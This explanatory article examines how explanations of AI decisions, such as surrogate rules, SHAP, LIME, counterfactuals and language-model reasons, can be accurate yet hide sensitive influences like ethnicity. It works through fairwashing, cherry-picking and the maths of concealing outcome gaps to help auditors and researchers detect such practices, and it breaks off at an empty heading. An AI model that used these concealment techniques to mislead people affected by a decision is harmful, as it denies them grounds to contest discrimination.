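# How explanations of AI decisions can mislead, and which sensitive influences they can hide

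## How AI decisions are explained, and to whom

Research on explainable AI tries to make machine-learning models' decisions understandable to people. Banks, employers, hospitals and universities use these models to score applications and cases, and the models often combine their inputs in ways that nobody can follow step by step. The people affected therefore depend on a simpler account of the decision that someone else has produced or chosen. That account can be accurate and still omit the factor that most influenced the decision.

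Suppose a university scores applicants with a model and rejects everyone below 50 points. When a rejected applicant asks why, the admissions office truthfully replies that her grades and essay were below average. It does not tell her that the model also deducted six points because of her ethnicity, and that she would have been admitted without this deduction. The applicant is the *explainee*, the person who receives the explanation. A case worker who must act on a score or an auditor who checks the model can also be an explainee. The university is the *explanation provider*, the party that produces or selects the explanation. The provider usually runs the model, although Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, point out that the provider need not own the model. Ethnicity is a *sensitive influence* here, meaning a factor that affected the decision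 and is ethically or legally significant. Gender can also be one, as can a commercial interest that the provider does not disclose.

The applicant is invented, but the situation has a precedent. In December 1986, two senior lecturers at St George's Hospital Medical School in London told the Commission for Racial Equality that the school's screening program discriminated against women and people with non-European-sounding names. A colleague had written the program to save work, and the school hoped it would also make selection more consistent, according to a 1988 editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The Commission published its report in February 1988, and the school accepted that the allegations were proven, according to *St Georges Medical School* (1988) in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament.

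Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported in September that AI had removed half the applications to a publicly funded British research call before any person read them. The Harvard Crimson's *Former DOJ Civil Rights Chief Says Division Exploring AI Use* (2026) reported that, in remarks on alleged discrimination in admissions, the former head of the US Justice Department's civil rights division said she had opened more than 100 investigations into universities.

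### Four forms of explanation

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes transparency, where a person can understand how the model works, from *post-hoc explanation*, which someone produces afterward for a model whose workings are hidden. Research on misleading explanations mostly concerns four kinds of post-hoc explanation: surrogate rules, feature attributions, counterfactuals, and reasons written by a language model.

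To compare them, suppose the hidden model is very simple. It adds half the applicant's grade average to 0.3 times her essay mark, then subtracts six points if she belongs to an ethnic minority. This applicant does, and with 68 for grades and 55 for the essay, she scores 34 + 16.5 − 6 = 44.5, and the university rejects her.

A *surrogate model* is a simple model, such as a short list of rules, that the provider offers as a description of the complex one. To make it, the provider runs the complex model on a set of cases, records the decisions, and searches for a few rules that reproduce them as closely as possible. A reader applies the first rule on the list that fits a case, or a default decision if none fits. The applicant might receive the explanation "We reject candidates with grades below 70 and an essay mark below 60." The rules can describe the model as a whole or only its behaviour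 on cases similar to hers.

A *feature attribution* gives each input a number for its contribution to one decision. For the applicant, it could be "grades −1, essay −1.5, ethnicity −4.5". The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, calculate these numbers by changing the inputs and observing the model's outputs, without examining its internal workings.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which starts from the applicant's file and makes many altered copies of it. LIME runs the model on each copy and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies most like the original more heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. They describe the model only near this one file, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a feature can matter a great deal to the model overall but hardly at all near a particular case, or the reverse.

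*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the applicant's features, and the winnings are the difference between her score and the average score. The calculation starts from the average, which is the best guess when nothing is known about her. It then reveals her features one at a time and records how far the expected score moves at each step. The order can affect the size of the steps, so SHAP averages each feature's step over all possible orders. A model normally cannot run on a file with blanks, so the common version, Kernel SHAP, fills them with values from other people in the training data, runs the model on these composite files and averages the results (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019, *Explaining individual predictions when features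 are dependent*).

For a score that is a plain weighted sum, and features that are statistically independent of each other, all this shrinks to one line:

SHAP value of a feature = weight × (applicant's value − reference group's average)

Aas and colleagues give the proof. Suppose the reference group is all applicants, with average marks of 70 for grades and 60 for the essay, and a quarter of them belong to the minority. Her grades then contribute 0.5 × (68 − 70) = −1, her essay 0.3 × (55 − 60) = −1.5, and her ethnicity −6 × (1 − 0.25) = −4.5. The total is −7, which is the difference between her score of 44.5 and the average of 51.5. A majority applicant would get +1.5 for ethnicity from the same model. SHAP values are always relative to a comparison group, so changing the group changes the values.

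A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed it for people affected by automated decisions, because it requires no understanding of how the model works. A computer searches for the file closest to the real one that gets the desired result. Our applicant could truthfully be told either "with a grade average of 79 you would have been admitted" or "if you had belonged to the majority, you would have been admitted".

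Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. They then looked for changes that would give each of five students an average prediction. For the two black students, the changes were a different exam score "and you were 'white'". For the three white students, only the exam score changed, although the same network had made all five predictions. A counterfactual that changes race is therefore evidence that race affected that person's treatment, but race may still have affected the treatment of someone whose counterfactual leaves it unchanged. Wachter and colleagues add that such an influence does not by itself prove unlawful discrimination, since there may be a justification for it.

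Because many true explanations are available, it matters how the provider picks one. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines *cherry-picking* as reporting a valid explanation that is not the best one by the provider's own stated criterion. If the university claims to prefer explanations with the fewest changes but tells the applicant that she needed 74 for grades and 64 for the essay, it has cherry-picked, because one change would have been enough. The explanation that she needed 79 for grades involves only one change, but so does the one that mentions ethnicity. A tie does not in itself count as cherry-picking, so the university can follow its criterion without mentioning ethnicity.

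Finally, a language model can read the file, decide, and write out its reasons: "The candidate shows promise, but her essay lacks focus." Lipton counted explanations in ordinary language as post-hoc. The stated reasons may not be what produced the decision, and asking for them can change the decision. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) had four open models judge 30,000 synthetic college applicants, once with a bare decision and once with an explanation. The models favoured applicants of low socioeconomic status even at equal academic performance. This preference grew when the models had to give an explanation, and the explanations openly cited the sensitive influence, treating the applicant's background as something to compensate for.

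### Fidelity and the outcome gap

Two measurements recur in the research, and Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, give formulas for both. *Fidelity* is the share of cases in which the explanation's predictions match the model's decisions. For a surrogate c, a model b and a set of n cases x,

fidelity = (1/n) × Σ 1[c(x) = b(x)]

where the bracket counts 1 if the two agree on a case and 0 if they do not. If the rules reproduce the model's verdict on 185 of 200 applicants, fidelity is 92.5%.

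High fidelity is easily mistaken for faithfulness. A *faithful explanation* names the factors that actually produced the decision, which fidelity does not measure. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) notes that an explanation can match a model closely while using entirely different features, provided that the features are correlated. This usually happens through a *proxy*, a permitted feature such as postcode or school from which a sensitive one can be partly or wholly inferred. If minority applicants come mostly from a handful of schools, a rule about schools will have much of the same effect as a rule about ethnicity.

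Goethals and colleagues, following earlier work, hold that a complex model generally has no single "true internal reason" for a decision and that no unique mathematical method exists for dividing the credit among its inputs. This is an objection to talking of faithfulness at all. It is a good reason not to treat −4.5 as the one correct figure for ethnicity, but a weaker reason to doubt that we can tell whether ethnicity counted at all. In the admissions case, changing only the ethnicity entry moves the score from 44.5 to 50.5 and turns a rejection into an offer, however the points are divided among the inputs.

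The *outcome gap* concerns groups. It is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, and the technical literature calls it the demographic parity difference:

outcome gap = |P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0)|

Here ŷ = 1 means a favourable decision and s marks which group the applicant belongs to. If 40% of majority applicants and 20% of minority applicants get in, the gap is 20 percentage points. The formula doesn't account for grades or anything else that might differ between the groups, so a model can have a gap even if it doesn't use ethnicity.

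### Leaving out ethnicity, and shrinking the gap

An explanation can hide a sensitive influence by not mentioning ethnicity or by understating the gap between groups, two problems that are often confused.

Omission can hide a sensitive influence even when an explanation has perfect fidelity. If every minority applicant went to one of three schools and nobody else did, the university could write rules that mention those schools but never ethnicity, and the rules would match the model in every case. An auditor who counted admissions under the rules would still find the full 20-point gap, but an applicant reading them would not learn that ethnicity was the reason. Feature attributions can also hide such an influence. Hinns and colleagues recount earlier work in which models were biased on real cases while their LIME and SHAP explanations appeared unbiased. This trick works because the altered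 copies that these methods feed to the model often look unlike any real person's file.

Suppose instead that the university wants to look even-handed to a regulator. Each group has 100 applicants, and the model admits 40 from the majority and 20 from the minority. The university searches for rules that would admit 35 and 30. These rules can disagree with the model on as few as 15 people, rejecting five majority applicants it admits and accepting ten minority applicants it rejects. Fidelity is still 92.5%, but the gap in admission rates has fallen from 20 points to 5. Aïvodji and colleagues measured this kind of concealment in their study of *fairwashing*, the use of explanations to make an unfair model appear fair.

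A check designed for one of these problems will miss the other. Searching the rules for a forbidden word will not show that they understate a gap. If the rules reproduce the gap perfectly, recomputing it from them will not reveal that ethnicity was an input.

A program can discriminate even when its outcomes look fair. At St George's, black and Asian students seemed well represented in every year of the student body, according to Times Higher Education's *Figure it out*, but the investigation found that the screening program discriminated. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, explains that a model can pass every standard test of fair outcomes and still weigh the same facts differently for different groups. For example, two loan applicants who differ only in their group might both get the loan, although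 the model penalises debt more heavily for one and rewards income more generously for the other.

### Deception and accident

Goethals and colleagues analyze only providers who knowingly choose the explanation that suits them. The motives they list are avoiding liability, acting on the provider's own beliefs, and profit. The chosen explanation can be technically correct, as the remark about the applicant's grades was. Their analysis leaves out providers who mislead "by accident", for instance because they don't know what the explainee needs, but other kinds of accident are easy to find.

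Some misleading explanations come from the tools that produce them. Kernel SHAP assumes features are independent when it fills in values for the ones it leaves out, but in real data they rarely are. Aas and colleagues warn that when features are strongly dependent, the explanations may be very wrong, even for a simple linear model. An admissions office with correlated data on schools, grades and ethnicity could run standard software in good faith and send out misleading numbers.

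Explanations can also mislead because of how people interpret them, even when no one intends to deceive. Ehsan and Riedl (2021), in *Explainability Pitfalls*, call these unintended harmful effects "explainability pitfalls" and reserve the term "dark patterns" for intentional trickery. Their example is a study in which people watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava. The robots behaved identically but explained themselves differently. One displayed only unlabelled numbers, which were its internal estimates of how good each available move was. Unexpectedly, people with and without a background in AI both placed unwarranted faith in these numbers. Those with a background in AI associated mathematics with logical thinking, while the others took numbers they could not understand as a sign of intelligence. Because the robots' task was very different from a decision such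 as university admission, the study shows that such effects occur but not how common they are when a person's own prospects are at stake.

Whether an organisation misleads people deliberately can also be unclear. Lipton cautions that when the aim is to satisfy the audience, people may, "deliberately or not", optimise an algorithm to present misleading but plausible explanations, and compares this with how humans account for their own decisions in hiring and college admissions. A university that tried several styles of rejection letter and kept the one that drew the fewest complaints could end up with letters that never mention ethnicity, even if nobody decided to hide its influence. Applicants lose the same grounds for a challenge whether or not the omission was deliberate. Ehsan and Riedl say that pitfalls turn into dark patterns when someone sets the traps on purpose, as would happen here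 if the university learned why the letter drew fewer complaints and kept using it.

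## Arguments about selection: when a true explanation misleads

Admissions officers could hide discrimination behind respectable reasons before they used models to score applicants. Lipton writes that when they explain their decisions by citing virtues such as leadership or originality, these reasons "often disguise racial or gender discrimination". He attributes this finding to several journalists and social scientists but cites only a 2014 New York Times opinion article about Harvard's treatment of Asian Americans. His remark is also about human decisions, not software.

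Citing a lack of leadership is an effective way for a committee to hide other reasons for rejecting an applicant. She can compare her grades with the average, but she has no standard for checking the committee's opinion of her leadership.

### Five ways to mislead

The applicant in the earlier example scored 68 for grades and 55 for her essay. Her marks were worth 50.5 points, enough for a place, but the six-point deduction for ethnicity lowered her total to 44.5. The university could answer her in at least five ways that would keep her from understanding this.

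An explanation can be true and still leave out the deduction, as in "Your grades and essay were below average" or "with a grade average of 79 you would have been admitted".

A true explanation can mislead by naming a proxy for a sensitive influence. Suppose a model deducts points from ethnic minority applicants, nearly all of whom come from three schools. One of them might be told, "Applicants from your school scored poorly this year." This would be true, because the deduction lowered their scores, but she would probably take it as a comment on the school's teaching. If the model instead deducted points for attending those schools, even a complete list of its inputs would not include ethnicity.

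The university can disclose everything and still mislead the applicant by shifting the emphasis. It could discuss her essay for three paragraphs and mention "contextual adjustments, including ethnicity" only in the last line.

The framing of a disclosed fact affects how she understands it. The university could write that she "finished 5.5 points short after a standard adjustment for ethnicity", or that her marks "were high enough until we deducted six points for ethnicity". Both sentences disclose the deduction, but a reader of the first could easily conclude that she would have failed without it. Giving her a target to reach is another kind of framing. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) warn that counterfactuals tend to feature whatever is easiest to change, and so might lead people to believe that factors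 under their control decided the outcome.

Finally, the university can say something false, for instance by blaming an interview that the model never considered. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from lending, in which a bank blames insufficient income although income had no effect on the decision. This is the riskiest method, because anyone who can run the model can change the interview mark and see that the score stays the same. The same person could also discover the deduction for ethnicity, but would not find a false sentence in any of the other letters.

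In Lipton's example, the committee may have rated minority applicants lower on leadership, which makes the rating a proxy for minority status, or it may be lying about having assessed leadership at all.

### What a provider can hide

Ethnicity and gender are the best-known examples. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a woman she would have got her loan if she had earned more than $3,000, spent ten more years in her job and asked for $100,000 less. The bank knows that she would also have got it if she had been a man, but deliberately withholds this. To hide the influence of gender more thoroughly, the bank would also leave out proxies for gender, since a reader might recognise them.

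Providers can also conceal where their data came from. For example, "commitment to the course" might be a teacher's rating or a figure the university calculated from an applicant's browsing history. Barocas and colleagues worry that if lenders judged people by their friendships on social media, people would change or hide those friendships to get better credit. A lender that wants to keep using such data therefore has a reason not to disclose that it does.

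Commercial interests are harder to spot, because an explanation that serves them can still be good advice. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender explaining a refusal has to decide which loan the applicant should aim for. The lender can describe the changes that would qualify her for its most profitable interest rate, and she may never learn that different changes would have got her a cheaper loan.

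Providers can also easily leave out their own mistakes. In another example from Martens and colleagues, the maker of a self-driving car blames an accident on bad roads and human error, which did contribute, but omits the car's delayed braking. A university could similarly omit a clerical error. If a clerk had typed 55 for an essay that earned 75, "the model rejected you because of a low essay mark" would accurately describe the model's decision. But it would hide the error that caused the rejection, since the correct mark would have brought her to 50.5 points even after the deduction.

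### Room to choose

A provider can usually choose among several explanations for the same decision. Goethals and colleagues compare several programs that generate counterfactual explanations, using one rejected applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One program changed only the bank account entry and another only the entry for other investments. A third changed all fourteen entries in the file, including sex. A provider can switch programs or adjust a program's settings. If the program makes random choices, the provider can also run it repeatedly until it produces a convenient explanation.

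In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that this freedom to choose among explanations makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable in adversarial contexts, where the two sides have opposing interests. University admissions are one example. A rejected applicant might use her explanation to contest the decision, so the university benefits most from an explanation that gives her no grounds to do so. Fear of losing her trust might keep the university honest if they dealt with each other repeatedly, but most applicants ask only once. Having many explanations is useful when developers debug their own model, because everyone involved wants the most informative one.

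Bordt and colleagues also measured how much freedom providers have in choosing explanations. In a dataset of German loan applicants, each described by 20 features, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for every person. On a diabetes dataset, two different kinds of model made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but SHAP could give different explanations even when the models agreed. A provider can therefore influence its explanations by choosing between two equally good models before anyone asks for an explanation.

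The choice of comparison group also affects the explanation. Bordt and colleagues show with an artificial dataset that changing the group can move almost all the credit in a SHAP explanation from one feature to another. In the admissions model, ethnicity contributed −4.5 when the university compared the applicant with everyone who applied. If it compares her only with other minority applicants, ethnicity contributes −6 × (1 − 1) = 0. Assuming these applicants have the same average marks as everyone else, her explanation becomes "grades −1, essay −1.5, ethnicity 0". The calculation is correct, and the university could defend its choice of group as comparing like with like.

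Bordt and colleagues conclude that examiners should ignore the provider's explanations. An examiner can check whether an explanation is related to the model at all only if she can run the model on cases she chooses, and then she can test it for discrimination directly. This advice is sound for a regulator but less helpful to a single applicant, who cannot run the model. A group of applicants could, however, pool their decisions and letters.

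### Motives

Avoiding liability is the most obvious reason to hide ethnicity among the three motives that Goethals and colleagues list. They describe a bank that lends mostly to one demographic group without justification. The bank tells a rejected applicant that he would have got the loan with twice his income, but not that he would also have got it as a member of the favoured group. DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, makes this omission easy because it lets users choose which features may appear in them. If the bank excludes demographic features, no counterfactual will reveal discrimination.

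A provider acting on its beliefs can use explanations to discriminate even when the model treats everyone alike. In one scenario, an employer gives the applicants it prefers small, practical suggestions, but gives older applicants and people with certain health conditions suggestions they cannot act on. All the suggestions can be true, but only the preferred applicants can use them to improve their chances next time. In another scenario, an organisation that wants stricter immigration rules has a model that predicts how well immigrants will integrate. It publicises the importance of language skills and employment in the model's predictions and plays down the role of government support.

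Goethals and colleagues suggest that, for profit, a hospital might favour explanations that lead to expensive treatments, and an insurer those that lead to cheap ones.

Greene and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, describe how a provider could earn money from explanations. On an "explanation platform", advertisers would bid for space next to each explanation. For example, a job applicant might read that she would have got an interview if her CV had included the programming language Python, and see an advertisement for a Python course beside it. Greene and colleagues see a benefit in this, because few organisations were offering explanations to consumers and advertising income might persuade more to start. They also foresee "spam explanations", to which a provider adds unnecessary factors to raise the price. The platform was a proposal, and they simulated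 its possible effects using lending data.

Under this scheme, admissions software that always chose the explanation with the highest bid would hide ethnic discrimination even if nobody at the university wanted to. One explanation is that our applicant would have got in with an essay mark of 74, and an essay-coaching company would pay to advertise next to it. If the university added an unnecessary improvement in grades, private tutors would bid too. The explanation that mentions ethnicity would attract no such bids, because no company can sell applicants a way to change their ethnicity.

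### When selection is wrong

An obvious objection is that every explanation is selective. A model may use hundreds of features, and Barocas and colleagues agree that an explanation covering all of them would overwhelm the reader. If leaving features out were a fault in itself, no usable explanation would be honest.

As Barocas and colleagues describe United States credit law, lenders who refuse credit must give specific reasons, in practice no more than four, and may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. One method in the official guidance is to pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants. In the admissions example, this method ranks ethnicity first at 4.5 points, followed by the essay at 1.5 and grades at 1, so a university with room for two factors would have to include ethnicity. A short explanation can be honest, but brevity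 does not justify reporting only the two smallest of three factors.

An explanation's brevity doesn't by itself show whether its selection of factors is wrong, and several criteria could be used to judge this. A provider is cherry-picking if it departs from its own stated criterion for what to include. An auditor can check this without guessing at anyone's motives, but the provider chooses the criterion. A university could announce that its letters mention only things applicants can change, which sounds considerate but would keep ethnicity out of every letter, even if it affected the decision.

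Another test is whether the selection leaves the person unable to contest the decision. Barocas and colleagues note that people may not recognise when to contest a rejection unless they know that a characteristic outside their control led to it. The university's considerate rule fails this test, whether the university adopted it out of cunning or carelessness.

Being able to contest a decision matters less when the hidden influence is commercial. Suppose a majority applicant has 60 for grades and 55 for her essay, which give her a total of 46.5 points. Raising either mark to 67 would have got her in. The university tells her about the essay because a coaching company has paid it to. She loses no grounds for appeal, because the model made no deduction and her marks were too low.

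She would probably still object if she found out about the payment. This suggests a third test, which is whether the explainee would reject the influence on her if she knew about it. The university might have sent the same letter because an essay is quicker to improve than a grade average, and few applicants would mind that. The test separates the two cases, but its result depends on the person, since some applicants might not care who paid as long as the advice was good.

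Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, looks at the provider's reasons instead. On his "indifference view", an influence is manipulative if the influencer aims at some effect but did not choose that influence in order to reveal reasons to the other person. His example is a politician who puts a picture of foreign-looking people in an advertisement to stir up hatred, not to give anyone a reason to vote. The manipulator need not intend harm. An organisation that picks a way of explaining its algorithm to make a good impression, or merely because its software library includes it, can also manipulate people.

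Klenk developed this argument in response to Wang's *Transparency as Manipulation?* (2022), which holds that even accurate disclosure can manipulate. As Klenk reconstructs Wang's argument, people who learn how the American FICO credit score works start to regard its standards as natural. They pay their bills on time, which benefits lenders, and stop asking whether the system is fair. Klenk replies that any unfairness lies in the scoring system, and that saying nothing about the system would hardly be better. He asks instead why the organisation chose to disclose it in this way.

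Klenk accepts some odd consequences of the indifference view. A university that sincerely tries to inform its applicants and fails has not manipulated them. If it only wants to calm them down, it has manipulated them even if its letter happens to tell them everything they need. Outsiders can rarely establish why a provider chose one explanation over another. For influences such as ethnicity, it is more useful to test whether the explanation deprives applicants of the means to contest the decision, because an examiner can check this by comparing the letter with the model's behaviour. Klenk's view is better suited to deciding how much to blame the university.

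### Selecting for the explainee's own good

Some researchers think providers should choose explanations partly for their effect on people. Franklin (2022), in *The Influence of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, borrows the distinction between nudges and boosts from behavioural science. A *nudge* steers people toward a choice without removing options or significantly changing their financial incentives. A *boost* improves their knowledge or skills so they can choose better for themselves, and it works only if they know about it and want to learn. Franklin suggests that feature attributions for a single decision resemble nudges, because they put a few relevant facts in front of someone who is about to decide. He places counterfactuals and explanations of a whole model closer to boosts, because they can teach people how a system behaves. He outlines an experiment to test such effects, in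 which doctors would diagnose pneumonia with an AI tool and then, two weeks later, without it.

People do not always learn how a system behaves from counterfactuals. Our applicant learns that she needed a grade average of 79, but a majority applicant with the same essay mark needed only 67. The explanation she receives is true of her case, but it would mislead her about the standard the university applies to others.

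There is still a good case for nudging. Franklin cites research in which people found more detailed explanations less useful and less trustworthy, so a provider that selects carefully may inform people better than one that discloses everything. *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024) goes further and describes software that predicts how showing or emphasising an explanation will affect the user's decision, then picks the presentation most likely to bring the user closer to the AI's recommendation. Users can still ignore the recommendation. In a stock-trading simulation, the software appeared to help some users but not others.

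This approach depends on knowing which decision is better. In a trading simulation, the better decision is the one that makes more profit. But a university and an applicant it rejected may disagree about whether she should appeal, and if the university decided what the software recommends, it could use the same technique to discourage her.

Even a well-meaning provider needs to know a lot about the people it wants to help. To find the most useful explanation for an applicant, a lender might have to learn about her health, family and plans, invading her privacy to respect her autonomy. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox.

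An explanation chosen out of kindness can also hide the same facts as one chosen out of self-interest. Goethals and colleagues mention that providers might avoid explanations that reinforce stereotypes, but doubt that unregulated organisations should have the power to decide this. If an admissions officer left out the deduction for ethnicity to spare an applicant's feelings, she would be no better able to appeal than if he had done it to protect the university. Nudging is easier to defend when she could appeal on the same grounds whichever explanation she received, and when the university is willing to tell her how it chose the explanation, for instance by adding "we mention the mark that applicants can usually improve fastest".

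Readers cannot tell from argument alone how often providers select explanations in misleading ways. Goethals and colleagues wrote their scenarios as warnings, before organisations had widely adopted these methods. In 2026 Martens and colleagues, including Goethals and Greene, still listed the frequency and severity of such harms as a topic for future research. These are difficult to measure because an outsider needs both the letters and access to the model to see what the letters omit. Readers also cannot tell from argument alone whether a selective explanation convinces the people who receive it. An applicant who reads that her essay was below average might believe it or might suspect that the university left something out.

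## Mathematical results: why an accurate explanation can leave out ethnicity

Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that an accurate explanation of a model can leave out ethnicity even when the model uses it. Their two theorems concern explanations that omit a sensitive influence. A related calculation shows how much fidelity a provider must give up to understate the outcome gap, and another result concerns what a person can verify with only one explanation. These results establish what is possible and are not evidence that real providers give such explanations.

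### A perfect proxy

In the earlier example, every minority applicant went to one of three schools and nobody else did, so a rule that deducts points for attending those schools, instead of for ethnicity, has 100% fidelity.

Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with two numerical features, a permitted one, x₁, and a prohibited one, x₂, which are always equal. The model B makes a favourable decision when x₂ is at least 0, and the explanation E predicts one when x₁ is at least 0. Let L(E, B) be the share of cases in which E and B disagree, so that fidelity is 1 − L(E, B). Since x₁ can replace x₂ wherever it appears,

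L(E, B) = P(1[x₁ ≥ 0] ≠ 1[x₂ ≥ 0]) = P(1[x₁ ≥ 0] ≠ 1[x₁ ≥ 0]) = 0

The proof works because fidelity measures agreement only on the kinds of people who occur in the data. The school rule and the model would disagree about a minority applicant from a fourth school, but the data contain no such applicants. Anyone who could run the model on an invented one would see the difference.

Calling such an explanation misleading requires an assumption about its readers. Lakkaraju and Bastani assume that people trust a model if its explanation includes the features they expect, omits the ones they consider prohibited, and reaches some minimum fidelity. The theorems do not establish this assumption, and Lakkaraju and Bastani tested it separately with law students.

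Perfect proxies are unusual, but close ones exist in real data. In the Adult dataset, a set of census records that researchers often use to test income predictions, *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) identifies the family relationships "Husband" and "Wife" as proxies for being male and female. Proxies for small groups are easier to miss. Mutual information, a common measure of association, is insensitive to rare values, so it linked the category "Asian-Pacific Islander" more strongly to the United States as native country than to China, India or Vietnam. Several features can also form a proxy together. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of a browsing history that reveals a person's gender.

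### An imperfect proxy

An explanation that relies on an imperfect proxy will get some cases wrong. Lakkaraju and Bastani's second theorem puts an upper limit on how many. It involves the original model, an imitation of it, and three short lists of rules:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B | The university's model, which uses ethnicity |
| E | The best short list of rules for B, which may mention ethnicity |
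| B₊ | The closest imitation of B that does not use ethnicity, which can be as complex as B |
| E′ | The best short list of rules for B₊, which may mention ethnicity |
| E₊ | The best short list of rules for B₊ that does not mention ethnicity |

Suppose there are 1,000 applicants and E disagrees with B on 20 of them, so L(E, B) = 0.02. Two more quantities measure how much an explanation loses by leaving out ethnicity.

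The *restriction error*, εR = L(B₊, B), is the error caused by removing ethnicity from the model. If B₊ and B disagree on 30 applicants, εR = 0.03.

The *acceptable relative error*, εA = L(E₊, B₊) − L(E′, B₊), is the additional error from removing ethnicity from the rules. If E₊ disagrees with B₊ on 60 applicants and E′ disagrees with it on 50, εA = 0.01. Lakkaraju and Bastani reverse the subtraction, which would make the result zero or negative, because E′ is by definition at least as accurate as E₊.

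E′ may mention ethnicity even though B₊ does not use it. For example, B₊ might approximate ethnicity with a long list of postcodes, and "ethnic minority" would then be a convenient shorthand for the list.

The theorem states that

L(E₊, B) ≤ L(E, B) + 2εR + εA

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.02 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.09. The university can therefore publish rules that never mention ethnicity and still match at least 91% of the model's decisions.

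The proof uses the triangle inequality. If two yes-or-no decisions about the same person differ, any third decision must differ from one of them. The disagreement between two models is therefore never more than the sum of their disagreements with a third. This gives

L(E₊, B) ≤ L(E₊, B₊) + εR

= L(E′, B₊) + εA + εR

≤ L(E, B₊) + εA + εR

≤ L(E, B) + 2εR + εA

The first line applies the triangle inequality with B₊ as the third model. The second uses the definition of εA. The third holds because E′ is the best list of rules for B₊, so E cannot be better. The last applies the triangle inequality again to get from B₊ back to B, which is why εR counts twice.

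The bound is useful only if both errors are small. Lakkaraju and Bastani expect a small εR when the permitted features are enough to reconstruct the prohibited one. εR is also small when ethnicity changes few decisions. If the six-point deduction turns only 30 of 1,000 offers into rejections, a model without the deduction differs from the original on only those 30 people, even if no other feature is related to ethnicity. Those 30 could still be a large share of the minority applicants.

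Lakkaraju and Bastani expect εA to be small because B₊ does not use ethnicity, so a good description of it should not need ethnicity either. This argument is less convincing if the proxy is as complicated as a browsing history. A short list of rules might then be unable to reproduce the proxy, and leaving out the word "ethnicity" would reduce fidelity more.

In the researchers' own test, leaving out race and gender made the explanation only slightly less accurate. They used records of about 32,000 people released on bail in the United States to build a model that predicted, partly from race and gender, which defendants would flee or commit another crime. Rules that mentioned race and gender matched 98.9% of the model's decisions on new cases, compared with 98.2% for rules that mentioned neither. However, the model was itself a list of rules, which probably made it easier to imitate than a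 neural network.

### The cost of shrinking the gap

To make the outcome gap look smaller, a provider needs rules that are wrong about some people.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a university, 100 of them from a minority. The model admits 20 of the 100 and 450 of the other 900, a gap of 30 percentage points. The university publishes rules that would admit the same people plus 25 minority applicants whom the model rejects. The minority's admission rate now appears to be 45%, and the gap 5 points. The rules are wrong about 25 people in 1,000, so their fidelity is 97.5% overall, but it is only 75% among minority applicants, because all 25 errors fall among those 100 people.

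No rules could shrink the gap this much with fewer errors. If p is the smaller group's share of applicants and r is the reduction in the gap, then

overall disagreement ≥ p × r

To see why, let d₀ and d₁ be the fractions of the two groups on which the rules and the model disagree. Each one-person change in the number admitted from a group requires at least one disagreement, so the rules can shift the groups' admission rates by at most d₀ and d₁, and the gap can shrink by at most d₀ + d₁. Overall disagreement is the average of d₀ and d₁, weighted by each group's share of applicants. Each group makes up at least a fraction p of applicants, so overall disagreement is at least p × (d₀ + d₁), which is at least p × r. In the example, this minimum is 0.1 × 0.25 = 2.5%.

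The cheapest method is to put all the errors in the smaller group. If the university instead made the majority's admission rate look 25 points lower, its rules would have to be wrong about 225 people, and fidelity would fall to 77.5%. The smaller the minority, the cheaper the concealment:

| Minority applicants among 1,000 | Errors needed to cut the gap by 25 points | Overall fidelity | Fidelity within the minority |
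|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 125 | 87.5% | 75% |
| 200 | 50 | 95% | 75% |
| 100 | 25 | 97.5% | 75% |
| 20 | 5 | 99.5% | 75% |

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, use essentially the same argument to ask how accurate a model can be if it must give two groups favourable decisions equally often even though their true outcomes differ. They compare predictions with true outcomes, whereas the calculation above compares rules with a model's decisions. They also warn that overall error can be small even when the error for the minority is large.

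Zhao and Gordon's result for separate groups also applies here. Since d₀ and d₁ add up to at least r, one of them must be at least half of r. An auditor who requires 95% fidelity within each group therefore knows that the rules understate the gap by at most 10 points. A difference in fidelity between the groups is weaker evidence, because some difference is inevitable when rules are imperfect, as Hinns and colleagues note.

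The formula gives the smallest possible loss of fidelity, which a provider may not be able to achieve. The university needs a short list of rules that picks out 25 rejected minority applicants and almost nobody else, and such a list may not exist. According to *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), the concealment fails if all high-fidelity explanations are about as unfair as the model. Explanations in the form of logistic regressions, a type of weighted sum, varied more in unfairness on the Adult data than on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, so a provider would have had more explanations to choose from on Adult.

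### The bouncer problem

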